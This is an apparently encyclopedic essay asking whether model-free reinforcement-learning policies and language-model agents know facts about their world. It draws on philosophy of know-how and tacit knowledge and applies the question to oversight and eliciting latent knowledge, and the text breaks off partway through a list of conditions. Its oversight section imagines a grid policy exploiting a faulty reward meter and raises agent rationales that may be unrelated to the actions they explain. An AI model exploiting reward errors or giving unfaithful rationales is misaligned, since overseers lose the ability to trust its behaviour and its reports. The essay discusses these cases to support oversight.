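# Does a Model-Free Policy Know Things About Its World? Know-How, Tacit Knowledge and AI Oversight

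## What a model-free policy is and why overseers ask what it knows

A model-free policy is a rule for acting that a computer system learns by trial and error, without building an explicit description of how its surroundings work. Such policies play video games and steer robots, and partly model-free versions guide the language models that now act as agents on computers. A policy that reliably finds its way out of a maze behaves much like a person who knows where the walls are. Whether the policy also knows where the walls are, and in what sense, is partly a philosophical question. It also matters to people who supervise AI systems, because some proposed supervision methods depend on getting a system to report what it knows.

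These policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical score instead of worked examples of the right answer. At each step the system receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the *reward*. The designers decide what earns it, for example 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Because a good action may earn a reward only many steps later, many methods also learn a *value function*, which estimates the future reward from a situation, or from an action in it. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

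A *world model* lets one predict how each action would change the environment. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and the action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, ask for less. They require only that a network's internal state contain a simple, non-trivial representation of the world's current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could meet their criteria without containing anything that predicts what follows a left turn. People who disagree about whether some network "has a world model" may therefore have different requirements in mind.

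### Learning without a model

The textbook model-free method is Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s, and after every move it corrects one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is the step size, which sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one.

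Suppose a robot at a junction has an estimate of 0.2 for turning left. It turns left, receives no reward, and arrives in a storeroom whose best action has an estimate of 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the fresher estimate for turning left is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The gap is 0.52, so the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.46. Some of the storeroom's value has passed back to the junction. The update briefly used the fact that left leads to the storeroom, to look up the 0.8, but the table stores only the resulting 0.46 and not where left leads.

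The robot picks the action with the highest estimate, except that during training it sometimes moves at random to try alternatives. When the estimates are stored in a table, they converge on the true values of the best possible behaviour, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. But Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that Q-learning may diverge once an approximation such as a neural network replaces the table.

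Policy-gradient methods can adjust the policy directly, without a table of values. In the simplest version, the system plays through a whole episode, adds up the reward, and shifts the network's parameters to make the actions it took more probable, with a bigger shift for a bigger total. Most versions first subtract a baseline, roughly the result normally expected from that situation, so that actions followed by worse-than-usual results become less probable. Because this training is noisy, many systems also learn a value function to supply the baseline, but even then no part of the system has to predict the next state.

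Model-based learning does require that prediction. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as two stages, first estimating from data how states follow from actions and what rewards they bring, then running a planning algorithm on the estimate. The two kinds of learner differ in how they adapt to change. Suppose someone removes whatever made the storeroom worth visiting. Once that fact is in a planner's model, however it got there, the planner will turn right at its next visit to the junction if right is now better. The Q-learner's value for turning left is still 0.46, and it has to walk into the storeroom, perhaps many times, before that value reflects the change. The model-free learner saves memory because it doesn't store a full description of the environment, but it may need far more experience to become competent.

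"Model-free" describes how a policy was trained, not what the trained policy contains. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, write that model-free agents neither learn nor have a model of the world, and that a trained agent chooses its action by looking it up. This is literally true if the policy is a table, but if it is a neural network, it is a conjecture about what happens between input and output. Training by reward allows a network to represent its surroundings without requiring it to, and a network that keeps track of where it is may well collect more reward. Li and colleagues point to reports of map-like representations inside navigation agents whose training was model-free. Ashton and Franklin also observe that the boundary between model-free and model-based methods is blurring, and that both kinds of training produce a policy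 function.

### What a value leaves out

Suppose the estimate for turning left has settled at 0.5. Left might lead to a slot machine that pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, or to a dispenser that pays 0.5 every time. The expected reward is 0.5 in both cases, so Q-learning with a shrinking step size converges to the same estimate, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate behaves the same way. Nobody can tell from the final estimate whether left leads to the slot machine or the dispenser.

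Somebody who had watched the training could tell the slot machine from the dispenser. If the estimate starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, a win at the slot machine moves the estimate to 0.55 and a loss moves it to 0.45, while the dispenser leaves it at 0.5. The learner received the information that distinguishes the two worlds but kept only the average.

This loss is a design choice. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average, and it achieved the best results of its time on a standard suite of Atari games. Such a learner would store "0 or 1, equally likely" for the slot machine and "0.5" for the dispenser. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this distribution gives more complete information about the randomness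 in rewards and transitions, but it does not measure how unsure the agent is about its environment. It is also not a world model, because it covers how much reward will come but not which room the robot will be in when it does.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) partly answers the question of how many values it would take to identify a single model of the world. It calls two models of an environment *value equivalent*, relative to a set of policies and a set of functions that assign numbers to states, if they produce the same value updates for all of them. With few policies and functions, many different models are equivalent, as the slot machine and the dispenser are. Each addition to the sets can rule out more models, until the only one left describes the environment perfectly. The 0.5 is therefore ambiguous because it is the answer to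 only one question about the world. This result is about models, however, and does not show that a policy trained on many tasks has such a model inside it. Other proofs address sufficiently general agents directly, under their own assumptions.

### Four cases

The *lookup table* is the junction robot's list of values, one entry for each situation and action. Every entry can be inspected, and changing one affects nothing else until further training. Lookup tables also show why we shouldn't judge what a system knows by its performance alone. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and think it unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

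A *network trained for one reward* replaces the list with a calculation. For example, it might take in a camera image and output a steering command. It uses the same parameters in every situation, so what it learns in one corridor changes what it does in the next, and it can compute intermediate quantities that nobody designed. But its behaviour gives an observer little evidence of what it knows, because all of that behaviour serves one goal.

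A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as an extra input. For example, it might turn left at a junction when told to reach the storeroom and right when told to reach the exit. An observer can hold the situation fixed, vary the goal, and see how the action changes. This gives much more evidence about how the policy's behaviour depends on the building's layout.

The last case is a *language-model agent*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that calls the model, runs the tools it requests and handles the results. Its training has at least two stages, which *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) sets out formally. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text.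 After pretraining, it learns from reward.

That later stage closely fits the framework of policies and rewards. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) defines the state as the text so far, an action as the choice of the next token, and the new state as the old text with that token added. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete, then 1 for success or 0 for failure. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every token in a right answer then scores +1 and becomes more probable, while every token in a wrong answer scores −1. This stage is model-free because the procedure uses no model of consequences. It doesn't use a value function either.

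The network that enters the reward stage, though, has already spent most of its training on prediction. It learned to predict text rather than the effects of its own actions, but much text describes what happens when somebody does something. Where an agent's environment responds with text, as a computer's command line does, a text predictor can guess the response. Van Duijn and colleagues describe arrangements in which one language model, under three different prompts, serves as the policy, the function that computes the next state and the function that assigns the reward. A table of action values could not compute the next state. Calling the whole agent model-free would hide the part of its training most likely to have given it something like a world model. The order of the stages is not fixed either. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) presents a method that rewards a model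 for predicting the next stretch of ordinary text, so the reward stage also trains prediction.

### The overseers' problem

A policy that controls an electricity grid might lower the load on one line every hot afternoon. Its overseers see the action and the good results, but not what the action depends on. The policy may be responding to signs that the line sags in the heat, or the meter that computes its reward may misread that line in the afternoon and the policy has learned to exploit the error. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on all the days so far, and the overseers want to know which is right before the meter is replaced or the policy is moved to another grid.

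In this way, a system may act on facts that its overseers cannot see. An *elicitation scheme* is an oversight method that tries to reveal these facts, either by making the system truthfully state what it knows or by attaching a *reporter*, a second model trained to answer questions by reading the first one's internal state. The best-known formulation of this task, eliciting latent knowledge, starts with a system that predicts what will happen. The grid policy outputs switch settings and may predict nothing, so it is not obvious that it contains any statement for a reporter to translate.

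### Three things "knows" could mean

Part of the difficulty is that someone who says a policy "knows" a fact about its world may mean any of three findings, which call for different evidence. The labels below are provisional, and whether any of the three findings counts as knowledge is a separate dispute.

*Recoverable information* is whatever an outsider could compute about the world from the policy, whether or not the policy uses it in that form. Suppose a table was trained with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the exit only, and the best action in some room has the value 0.729, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. An outsider can work out that the exit is four steps away, even though the table stores no distances and the robot doesn't need them to act. To do this, the outsider must know the discount factor and the reward rule, and must assume that moves never fail. Without that assumption, the same value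 could come from a single move that reaches the exit 72.9 per cent of the time and otherwise ends the run with nothing. Recoverable information can therefore be real and still depend as much on what the analyst brings to the calculation as on the policy.

*Tacit knowledge* is information held in an internal state that causes a whole pattern of behaviour, though its holder need not be able to state it. Suppose a network steers around a locked door from every room in a building, and one internal feature is responsible. Altering that feature should then change the route from every room at once. In a lookup table, each detour would be a separate entry with its own history of corrections, and no single change would undo them all. Two policies can therefore take identical routes but differ in tacit knowledge, so behaviour alone may not show whether a policy has it.

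*Available knowledge* is information that a system can use in many different tasks, including answering questions. A person who knows that a door is locked can walk round it, warn a visitor and call a locksmith. The grid policy can only output switch settings, so whatever information it holds about sagging lines is not available in this sense. A language-model agent can answer questions, but that does not make everything it acts on available. It could answer questions about heat and power lines from its pretraining, yet also have picked up a habit in its reward stage that depends on a faulty meter and shows only in its actions.

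## Whether knowing how to act is a kind of knowing facts

Philosophers separate knowing how to do something, such as swim, from knowing that something is true, such as that Turin is in Italy. *Intellectualists* hold that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts, or at least rests on it. *Anti-intellectualists* deny this. The dispute is mostly about people, but it also bears on a robot that reliably gets out of a maze. If the robot knows how to get out and the intellectualists are right, it also knows some fact about the route. If they are wrong, it may have the skill without knowing any fact, and someone who tries to make it state what it knows may be looking for factual knowledge it doesn't have.

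### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, made the classic case against intellectualism in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the idea that an act is intelligent because the agent first consults the relevant truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions of his main argument. Applied to a sailor tying a knot, the simplest goes like this:

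1. In tying the knot, the sailor uses her knowledge of how to tie it.
2. If know-how consists in knowing facts, she is using her knowledge of some fact about knots.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, she must first contemplate that fact.
4. Contemplating a fact is itself an action, so it takes know-how too.
5. That know-how must again consist in knowing some fact, which she must contemplate first, and so on without end.

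On these assumptions the sailor would never touch the rope. Sailors do tie knots, so at least one assumption is false. Ryle rejected the idea that know-how consists in knowing facts.

Carl Ginet (1975) instead rejects step 3, arguing that knowledge of a fact can guide an action directly. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because she knows that this opens the door, and she can do it without putting any such proposition to herself. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) likewise blames much of the resistance to intellectualism on a false picture of factual knowledge as inherently contemplative. He adds that if facts need a separate act to apply them, it is hard to see why know-how wouldn't need one too, and Ryle would then face a regress of his own.

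Some philosophers have revived the regress argument without assuming that people must contemplate a fact before acting on it. A chess player may know many maxims and still have to pick the one that suits the position. Picking well seems intelligent, so it seems to require know-how, which on the intellectualist view means applying yet another fact. Intellectualists reply that a good choice can be evidence of know-how even if know-how did not guide it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age though its age does not guide them.

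Computers make Ginet's reply easy to accept. When a model-based learner plans a route, the processor can run the planner without a further entry in the model instructing it to. So the regress does not show that a policy cannot act on facts. It does show that a stored fact does nothing by itself, which Ryle illustrated with a story adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts that too, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Ryle thought the student lacked the ability to draw the inference, and that no further information would supply it.

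### Habits and skills

Ryle did not count every reliable behaviour as know-how. He called know-how a disposition, but "not a single-track disposition like a reflex or a habit". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his example of the clove hitch, in which people who know how to tie the knot can also correct their own mistakes, teach it, criticise clumsy attempts and work back from a bad knot to the error that caused it. Ryle also contrasted a pupil who answers multiplication problems by rote with one who calculates the answers. He was inclined to credit only the second with know-how, even though both may get every problem in the book right.

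A frozen policy is one whose parameters no longer change because training has stopped. Once frozen, the junction robot's lookup table closely resembles the pupil who learned by rote. It holds one response for each situation, and no entry will change however often the robot runs into a newly closed door.

A network is harder to classify. It calculates its response, so it may handle a corridor it never met in training, as the second pupil handles a new sum. But if it only outputs steering commands, it can use whatever it has learned only to steer, not to criticise another robot's steering or work out where a failed run went wrong. A goal-conditioned policy can use what it learned to pursue different goals, but still only through movement. A language-model agent can do much more of what Ryle lists. It can write a computer program, explain it, find the mistake in somebody else's and repair its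 own after an error message. It can make that repair with frozen parameters because the error message becomes part of its input. Freezing a policy stops it from acquiring new dispositions, but the policy may still adjust its behaviour within an episode if it has a memory or can read its own history.

### Knowing a way to do something

The modern intellectualist analysis comes from Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's paper "Knowing How" (2001). They started from grammar. If Leslie knows where her bicycle is, then there is some place such that Leslie knows that her bicycle is there. Stanley and Williamson treated "how" in the same way:

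*S knows how to Φ if and only if, for some contextually relevant way w, S knows that w is a way for S to Φ, and S knows this under a practical mode of presentation.*

One way is enough. A cook who has a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

The grammatical argument is weaker than it looks in English. French speakers say that Marie "sait nager", literally "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowledge that never takes a question or a that-clause. Intellectualists have replies to both examples. But even if the grammatical argument succeeded completely, it would settle what people mean when they say that someone knows how to swim, but not whether any particular network meets the conditions for knowing how to do something.

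The last clause of the analysis deals with what philosophers call the sufficiency problem. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it and now knows that the swimmer's way is a way for her to swim, but she would still sink. Similarly, Rusu (2025) says in *Practical Modes of Presentation* that knowing you should kick a football in a certain way is not always knowing how to score.

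A *mode of presentation* is the way someone grasps a fact. If Jeremy Fantl forgets who he is, he can know that Jeremy Fantl is bald without knowing that he himself is bald. Both thoughts concern the same fact, but only "I am bald" would lead him to buy a hat. Stanley and Williamson proposed that a swimmer and a beginner know the same fact about the same way of swimming, but only the swimmer knows it under a practical mode of presentation.

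Many critics think this only renames the problem. John Koethe suspected that the practical mode presupposes the know-how it should explain. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that no appeal to such modes can solve the sufficiency problem. Stanley later tried to do without them by arguing that "could" is ambiguous. The instructor means that the beginner could swim that way after training, whereas know-how requires knowing a way in which she could swim as she is now. Glick answers this too, with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Mary, a strong swimmer, forgets how she swims, but her body stays the same. She then watches a film of herself swimming the day before. Although she now knows a way in which she could swim in her present physical state, she would still drown if she tried.

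### Practical knowledge as an executable program

Carlotta Pavese, an intellectualist, has tried to clarify practical modes of presentation by comparing them with computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a given system can carry out, and combines them in ways that the system can also carry out. On her view, people represent a task practically when they represent all its parts, and how those parts combine, through instructions they can execute. Anyone who represents a task this way can therefore perform it.

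Suppose a robot has three built-in operations: move forward one square, turn left and turn right. It can't execute "Go to the storeroom", but it can execute "Forward, forward, left, forward", which describes the same trip. A robot that could only follow walls would need a different program. The beginner at the pool is like a robot that has been told only "Go to the storeroom". She has a correct description of swimming, but it isn't made up of things she can do.

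Pavese's account explains what is practical about practical knowledge, but it doesn't imply that a machine knows something just because it runs a program, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies perfectly. Pavese uses programs to describe how someone grasps a proposition, and the person must also know that proposition.

Mosdell raises a different objection in *Work's Role in Learning How*. Early personal computers started up when somebody typed in the right commands, but the commands were sufficient only because the machine already had the mechanisms to act on them. If minds work like that, Mosdell asks, why does learning to skateboard take practice and not just instructions? Pavese answers that the learner needs practice to acquire the practical representation itself. Mosdell thinks this concedes the point, since practice must then build something besides knowledge of more truths.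 Language-model agents learn from both instructions and practice. A user can type a procedure into the prompt, which works if the model already has the abilities the procedure calls for. The reward stage changes the network's parameters without supplying it with a proposition.

Some philosophers doubt that concepts guide skilled movement, since the motor representations that psychologists posit are not conceptual. Pavese has extended her account to non-conceptual representations that break a task into basic operations. This version of intellectualism comes closest to counting a steering network as knowing how to steer. The network has no evident concept of a corridor, but it might well represent a turn in terms of the commands that produce it.

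### Objections from luck, belief, ability and animals

Most philosophers accept that a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. Yuri Cath's example is Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from a book called *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The page on light bulbs is accurate, but a disgruntled author filled the rest of the book with misleading instructions. Charlie was lucky to open it where he did, so he arguably doesn't know that this is the way to change a bulb. Cath thinks he plainly knows how to change one, though. If both judgments are right, know-how can't be a kind of factual knowledge.

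Stanley replied that other kinds of knowledge also appear to tolerate luck. If a teacher hands out slips with city names on them, the child who happens to get "Vienna" can seem to know what the capital of Austria is. Others insist that know-how does exclude luck, and an experimental study of people's judgements gave mixed results. A policy can be lucky in the same way as Charlie. Engineers might train the grid policy in a simulator where a typing error gives one line the wrong safe load, and an unrecorded repair might since have made that figure correct. The policy would then run the line well. Anyone who agrees with Cath about Charlie can credit the policy with know-how, but an intellectualist who thinks luck rules out know-how cannot.

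Another objection is that knowing a fact normally requires believing it, and skilled people often lack the right beliefs. Ball players quickly move their eyes to points ahead of the ball, but they believe that they watch it all the way. The usual reply is that people can have both a true and a false belief about their method, provided that a belief doesn't have to be something they would acknowledge. On Robert Stalnaker's account, people believe something if, roughly, they are disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. On this account, a player who reliably catches the ball by a certain method thereby believes that the method is a way to catch it.

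If we treat a policy's goal as a desire, this account requires very little for belief. Even the lookup table qualifies, because it acts in ways that would satisfy its "desire" if the storeroom were to the left. The account also makes it hard to determine what a belief is about. The junction robot's behaviour, for instance, doesn't settle whether its belief is about the slot machine or the dispenser. By contrast, Brogaard (2016), in *Knowledge-How and Perceptual Learning*, counts a state as a belief only if the subject can consciously access it. By that standard, a steering network almost certainly has no beliefs. The verdict on a policy depends more on what "belief" requires than on anything in Ryle's regress.

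Someone can also be able to do something without knowing how to do it. Katherine Hawley describes Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way Susie unknowingly taps on her cigarette packet. Susie can annoy Joe every time she tries, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him. The same could be true of the grid policy. If it lowers the load on hot afternoons only because the meter misreads, and this happens to keep the line from sagging, then it can protect the line without knowing how.

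Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this kind of case, and intellectualists use it. They argue that Susie can't annoy Joe *intentionally* because she has no true belief about what annoys him. Someone who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random doesn't defuse it intentionally either. If intentional action requires knowledge of the means, and know-how is the ability to act intentionally, then know-how requires knowledge of facts. Kieran Setiya objected that a man recovering from paralysis can intend to clench his fist, and succeed, without believing that he can. Intellectualists respond that a high enough degree of confidence may substitute for belief.

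There are also cases of know-how without ability. Boylan, in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, imagines that Rachmaninov permanently damages a finger and can no longer play parts of his Third Piano Concerto, though he remembers perfectly how he used to play them. Stanley and Williamson think that such a pianist keeps the know-how, which seems to count against the view that know-how is an ability. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, rejects Stanley and Williamson's argument for their view, and he has also proposed that an injured performer still has the ability but can't use it. A navigation policy whose robot has lost a wheel is in much the same state, since its parameters are intact and a mechanic can restore the performance without retraining.

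Animals seem to know how to do many things without having the concepts that propositions require. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food knows how to get fed, but it is less clear whether it knows *that* pressing brings food. Stanley and Williamson point out that people readily say a dog knows its owner is arriving. This is weak evidence that animals know facts, since people also say a thermostat knows when the room is cold. Michael Devitt thinks it "soft-minded anthropomorphism" to credit an ant with propositional attitudes just because it can find its way back to its nest. Bartels and May (2015), in *What a Theory of Knowledge-How Should Explain*, reply that crediting the ant with them seems absurd only if a proposition has to be a sentence in the ant's consciousness. It could instead be a rule that the ant's nervous system encodes, or even one that it merely realises by the way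 it is built.

Devitt thinks it matters whether a system represents a rule and then applies it, or simply embodies the rule, a distinction he borrows from computer science. The junction robot embodies the rule "take the action with the highest estimate", but no entry in its table represents that rule. Both sides of the dispute now also claim support from psychologists' evidence on amnesic patients who learn skills. For policies, Devitt's distinction is more useful than this evidence, because engineers can look inside a policy for a represented rule.

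### Two kinds of know-how, or only one kind of knowledge

Some philosophers think that each side is right about some cases. Brogaard, a former intellectualist, applies intellectualism to a novice who cooks a dish by following a recipe. The cook's desire for the dish and her belief that the recipe would produce it are enough to explain why she added cardamom. Brogaard applies anti-intellectualism to people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Professionals classify 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy but typically cannot say how they do it. She attributes their skill to changes in low-level perceptual processing, which are not beliefs about a procedure. Bartels and May also reject both camps, but they distinguish practical from theoretical knowledge by whether the knower has the relevant concepts. This would explain why people find practical knowledge so hard to put into words.

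Both proposals suit policies better than one answer for every case would. A language-model agent that follows written instructions resembles the cook, and a steering network resembles the chick sorter. The same agent could resemble the cook in some tasks and the chick sorter in others, depending on which part of its training produced each skill.

*Practicalism* is the reverse of intellectualism, the view that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how. Stephen Hetherington, its main defender, observes that someone who knows a fact can show it by believing it, answering a question, solving a problem or acting appropriately. He argues that the knowledge is the ability to do these things. Critics object that this gets the explanation backwards, because you would explain how you picked the right answer by saying you knew it was right, while on Hetherington's view you know it is right because you are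 able to pick it.

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, add an account of the machinery, based on neuroscience. For them an animal knows a fact when it can represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, store traces of it and use it to guide action. They count a system of internal states as representing the world if it has the function of meeting five conditions:

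- The structure of the states mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- Each state carries information, in that its presence makes the corresponding fact more probable.
- Signals from the thing represented can activate the state.
- Some of the states can occur when the thing is absent, as in memory.
- The states guide action because of the other four features.

Piccinini and Hetherington were writing about nervous systems, but nothing in the list mentions neurons. A lookup table fails the condition about absence because its entry for the storeroom is used only when the robot is in the storeroom. A network that detected a locked door two corridors ago and now takes the longer route could pass. An experimenter would have to find the state that carries the information about the door and show that removing it changes the route, which is roughly how neuroscientists establish the last condition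 in animals.

### Skill without a rationale

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that deep learning networks, which have many layers of artificial neurons, have know-how but mostly lack what it calls knowledge with a rationale. Its case for know-how is that people use know-how to recognise faces, translate and play Go, and networks do these things too. People usually can't explain how they recognise a face either, so a network's opacity doesn't count against its having the skill.

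The second half rests on an example from Leibniz. Every ancient people observed that day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but however many times they saw this, they could not have learned from it that the rule fails near the poles. Astronomy explained the rule, corrected it and connected it with evidence about tides and pendulums. Knowledge has a rationale when somebody can place it in a wider theory in this way. The paper argues that people cannot do this with a network's result if they cannot understand the network.

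It makes two exceptions. Research on explaining networks may yet succeed, and people can learn something from the data they trained a network on. Deep Patient, a network that predicted diseases from medical records, did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its builders suspected that it relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Those decisions reveal little about diabetes because the tests for it are routine at check-ups.

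The argument does not fully support its conclusion. Whether a network is intelligible depends partly on who is studying it, and a network could contain an orderly model of its surroundings that nobody has yet decoded. Most of the examples are also networks that output only a label or a move. Language-model agents routinely give rationales for their actions, and the harder question about them is whether those rationales had anything to do with the actions.

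### Verdicts on the four policies

The philosophers discussed here did not have these four policies in mind, so the table applies their conditions to new cases.

| Policy | Intellectualism | Ryle's anti-intellectualism | Brogaard's pluralism | Practicalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Knows no facts, unless acting as if something were true counts as believing it | A set of habits | Neither beliefs nor trained perception | Knows no facts, because no entry can stand for something absent |
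| Network trained for one reward | Undecided until someone finds an internal state that qualifies as a belief | At most a narrow skill | Like the chick sorter: skill without belief | Knows a fact if a state that represents it guides action |
| Goal-conditioned policy | Undecided, but it does treat different actions as means to different goals | A broader skill | Like the chick sorter, over more tasks | The same test, with more behaviour to test it on |
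| Language-model agent | The best candidate, for facts it can state and also act on | The widest range of skill | Like the cook where it follows stated procedures, if reporting can stand in for conscious access | May know facts explicitly where it can readily state them, and implicitly elsewhere |

An overseer cannot use intellectualism to infer a policy's knowledge from its success. An intellectualist attributes knowledge of a fact to a policy only if something in the policy represents a way of acting as a way to reach the goal, and the representation is true. On the strict view, its truth must also not be a matter of luck. If the policy lacks such a state, the intellectualist denies that it has know-how, however well it performs.

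Even if a policy passed, the analysis would guarantee only that it knows that *w* is a way to do the task. The grid policy, for example, might know that lowering the load on hot afternoons is a way to earn reward. The overseers want to know whether the line sags or the meter is faulty, and the policy could have this know-how without knowing either, just as a cook can know that a recipe works without knowing any chemistry.

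On an anti-intellectualist view, there may be no fact to elicit. AI researchers encountered this possibility in the 1970s, when they built *expert systems*, programs made of rules that they hoped to collect by interviewing experts. The experts often couldn't say what rules they used. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, concluded that an expert's skill is probably not the application of a theory, which would explain why extracting one was so hard. Their doubts about what neural networks could achieve now look mistaken, but this diagnosis does not depend on them. Another possible explanation, which Jerry Fodor had proposed in 1968, is that people follow such rules tacitly, without being able to say what they are.

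## Tacit knowledge and when it can be attributed

Fodor's proposal that people follow rules they cannot state was one version of an idea that several thinkers reached in the 1950s and 1960s. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave it its best-known form: "we can know more than we can tell." In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given lean, the curvature of the cyclist's path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists have heard of this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

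Polanyi thought that explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, and he did not limit tacit knowledge to people. Héder and Paksi, in *Non-Human Knowledge According to Michael Polanyi*, argue that in his view the tacit knowledge of animals underlies what humans know explicitly, a connection that some recent writers deny or ignore. But Polanyi's account is little help in deciding whether a particular animal or machine knows a particular fact.

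English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" They don't say "Is the man who tall is happy?", although the simple rule "move the first *is* to the front" would produce it. They evidently go by the structure of the sentence, but most of them could not say what rule they use. Noam Chomsky proposed in the 1960s that speakers have internalised a grammar and know its rules tacitly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that "tacit" distinguishes this knowledge from ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois. Speakers can rarely state what they know about their grammar, and it is largely inaccessible to consciousness.

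Fodor's 1968 paper turned this into a general argument about psychological explanation. Take somebody who can tie her shoes but cannot explain how:

1. Some sequence of operations would be a correct answer to the question "How does one tie one's shoes?"
2. The best simulation of this person ties shoes by running through that sequence.
3. Similar effects are evidence of similar causes, so she probably runs through it too.
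4. She therefore tacitly knows the answer to the question, and the sequence is a statement of what she knows.

This does not start Ryle's regress, because the sequence ends in elementary operations that the nervous system can carry out without further instructions. The word "best" is the weak point, because two programs can tie the same knot by different operations, and both are equally good if a simulation only has to match what people do.

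### When behaviour merely fits a rule

W. V. Quine raised this difficulty against Chomsky in 1970. He distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. A planet's path fits the law of gravitation, but nobody thinks the planet knows the law. Two different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences, so behaviour that fits one also fits the other. Quine asked what could make it true that a speaker who can state neither grammar is using one rather than the other.

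The same problem arises for machines. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour fits both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. A picture of a dog with slitted pupils could show which rule describes the network better, but not what inside the network produces the answer.

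The philosopher Gareth Evans replied to this kind of worry in 1981 with a small artificial language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its 100 sentences joins one name to one predicate. For example, "a" stands for John and "F" means bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of this language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another has 20 entries, one for each word, from which the same 100 meanings follow. Both theories fit anyone who speaks the language correctly.

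Evans treated the theories as rival claims about what is inside the speaker. She has 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, if the list is the right theory, but only 20 if the shorter theory is right. In the shorter theory, her disposition for "a" leads her to take any sentence containing "a" to be about John, and it works together with her disposition for the predicate in that sentence. For Evans, a disposition is an underlying state that causes her responses, not just the fact that she would give them. As Wright (1986) says in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, the right form for a theory of meaning then depends on the causal structure of physical states, presumably in the brain.

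The two speakers understand the same sentences today, but they should differ in how they learn. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences containing "a" and the ten containing "F", which takes 19 lessons because "Fa" is in both groups. A learner who forms a state for each word has now met every word and can work out the other 81 sentences without help, while a learner who forms a state for each sentence needs 81 more lessons.

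The two speakers should also differ in what they lose. If an injury destroys the state for "a", the speaker with 20 states stops understanding all ten sentences about John at once. The speaker with 100 states could lose the same ten only through ten separate failures. If those failures were random, the odds against their hitting ten sentences that all share a word would be more than 800 billion to one. Revision follows the same pattern. If the speaker with 20 states discovers from one sentence that "a" now names Harry, they will also reinterpret the other nine sentences containing "a".

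None of these signs is conclusive alone. A brain might keep ten separate states side by side, so that one injury removed them all. A learner might also work out each new sentence from its parts and then store the result separately. The way she learned would then suggest 20 states, but the way she lost sentences would suggest 100. Similarly, a network could generalise during training but end up with many separate routines. Even so, Evans had answered Quine by showing that a rule guides a speaker, whether or not she can state it, if the states that produce her behaviour divide up as the rule does.

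### Davies's conditions

Martin Davies developed this idea into an account of tacit knowledge that was meant to cover neural networks. It lies between two extremes. A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up in a store, as an expert system does, while a system merely *conforms* to a rule if its behaviour fits. For tacit knowledge Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

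- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs stand for something, here landmarks and cities.
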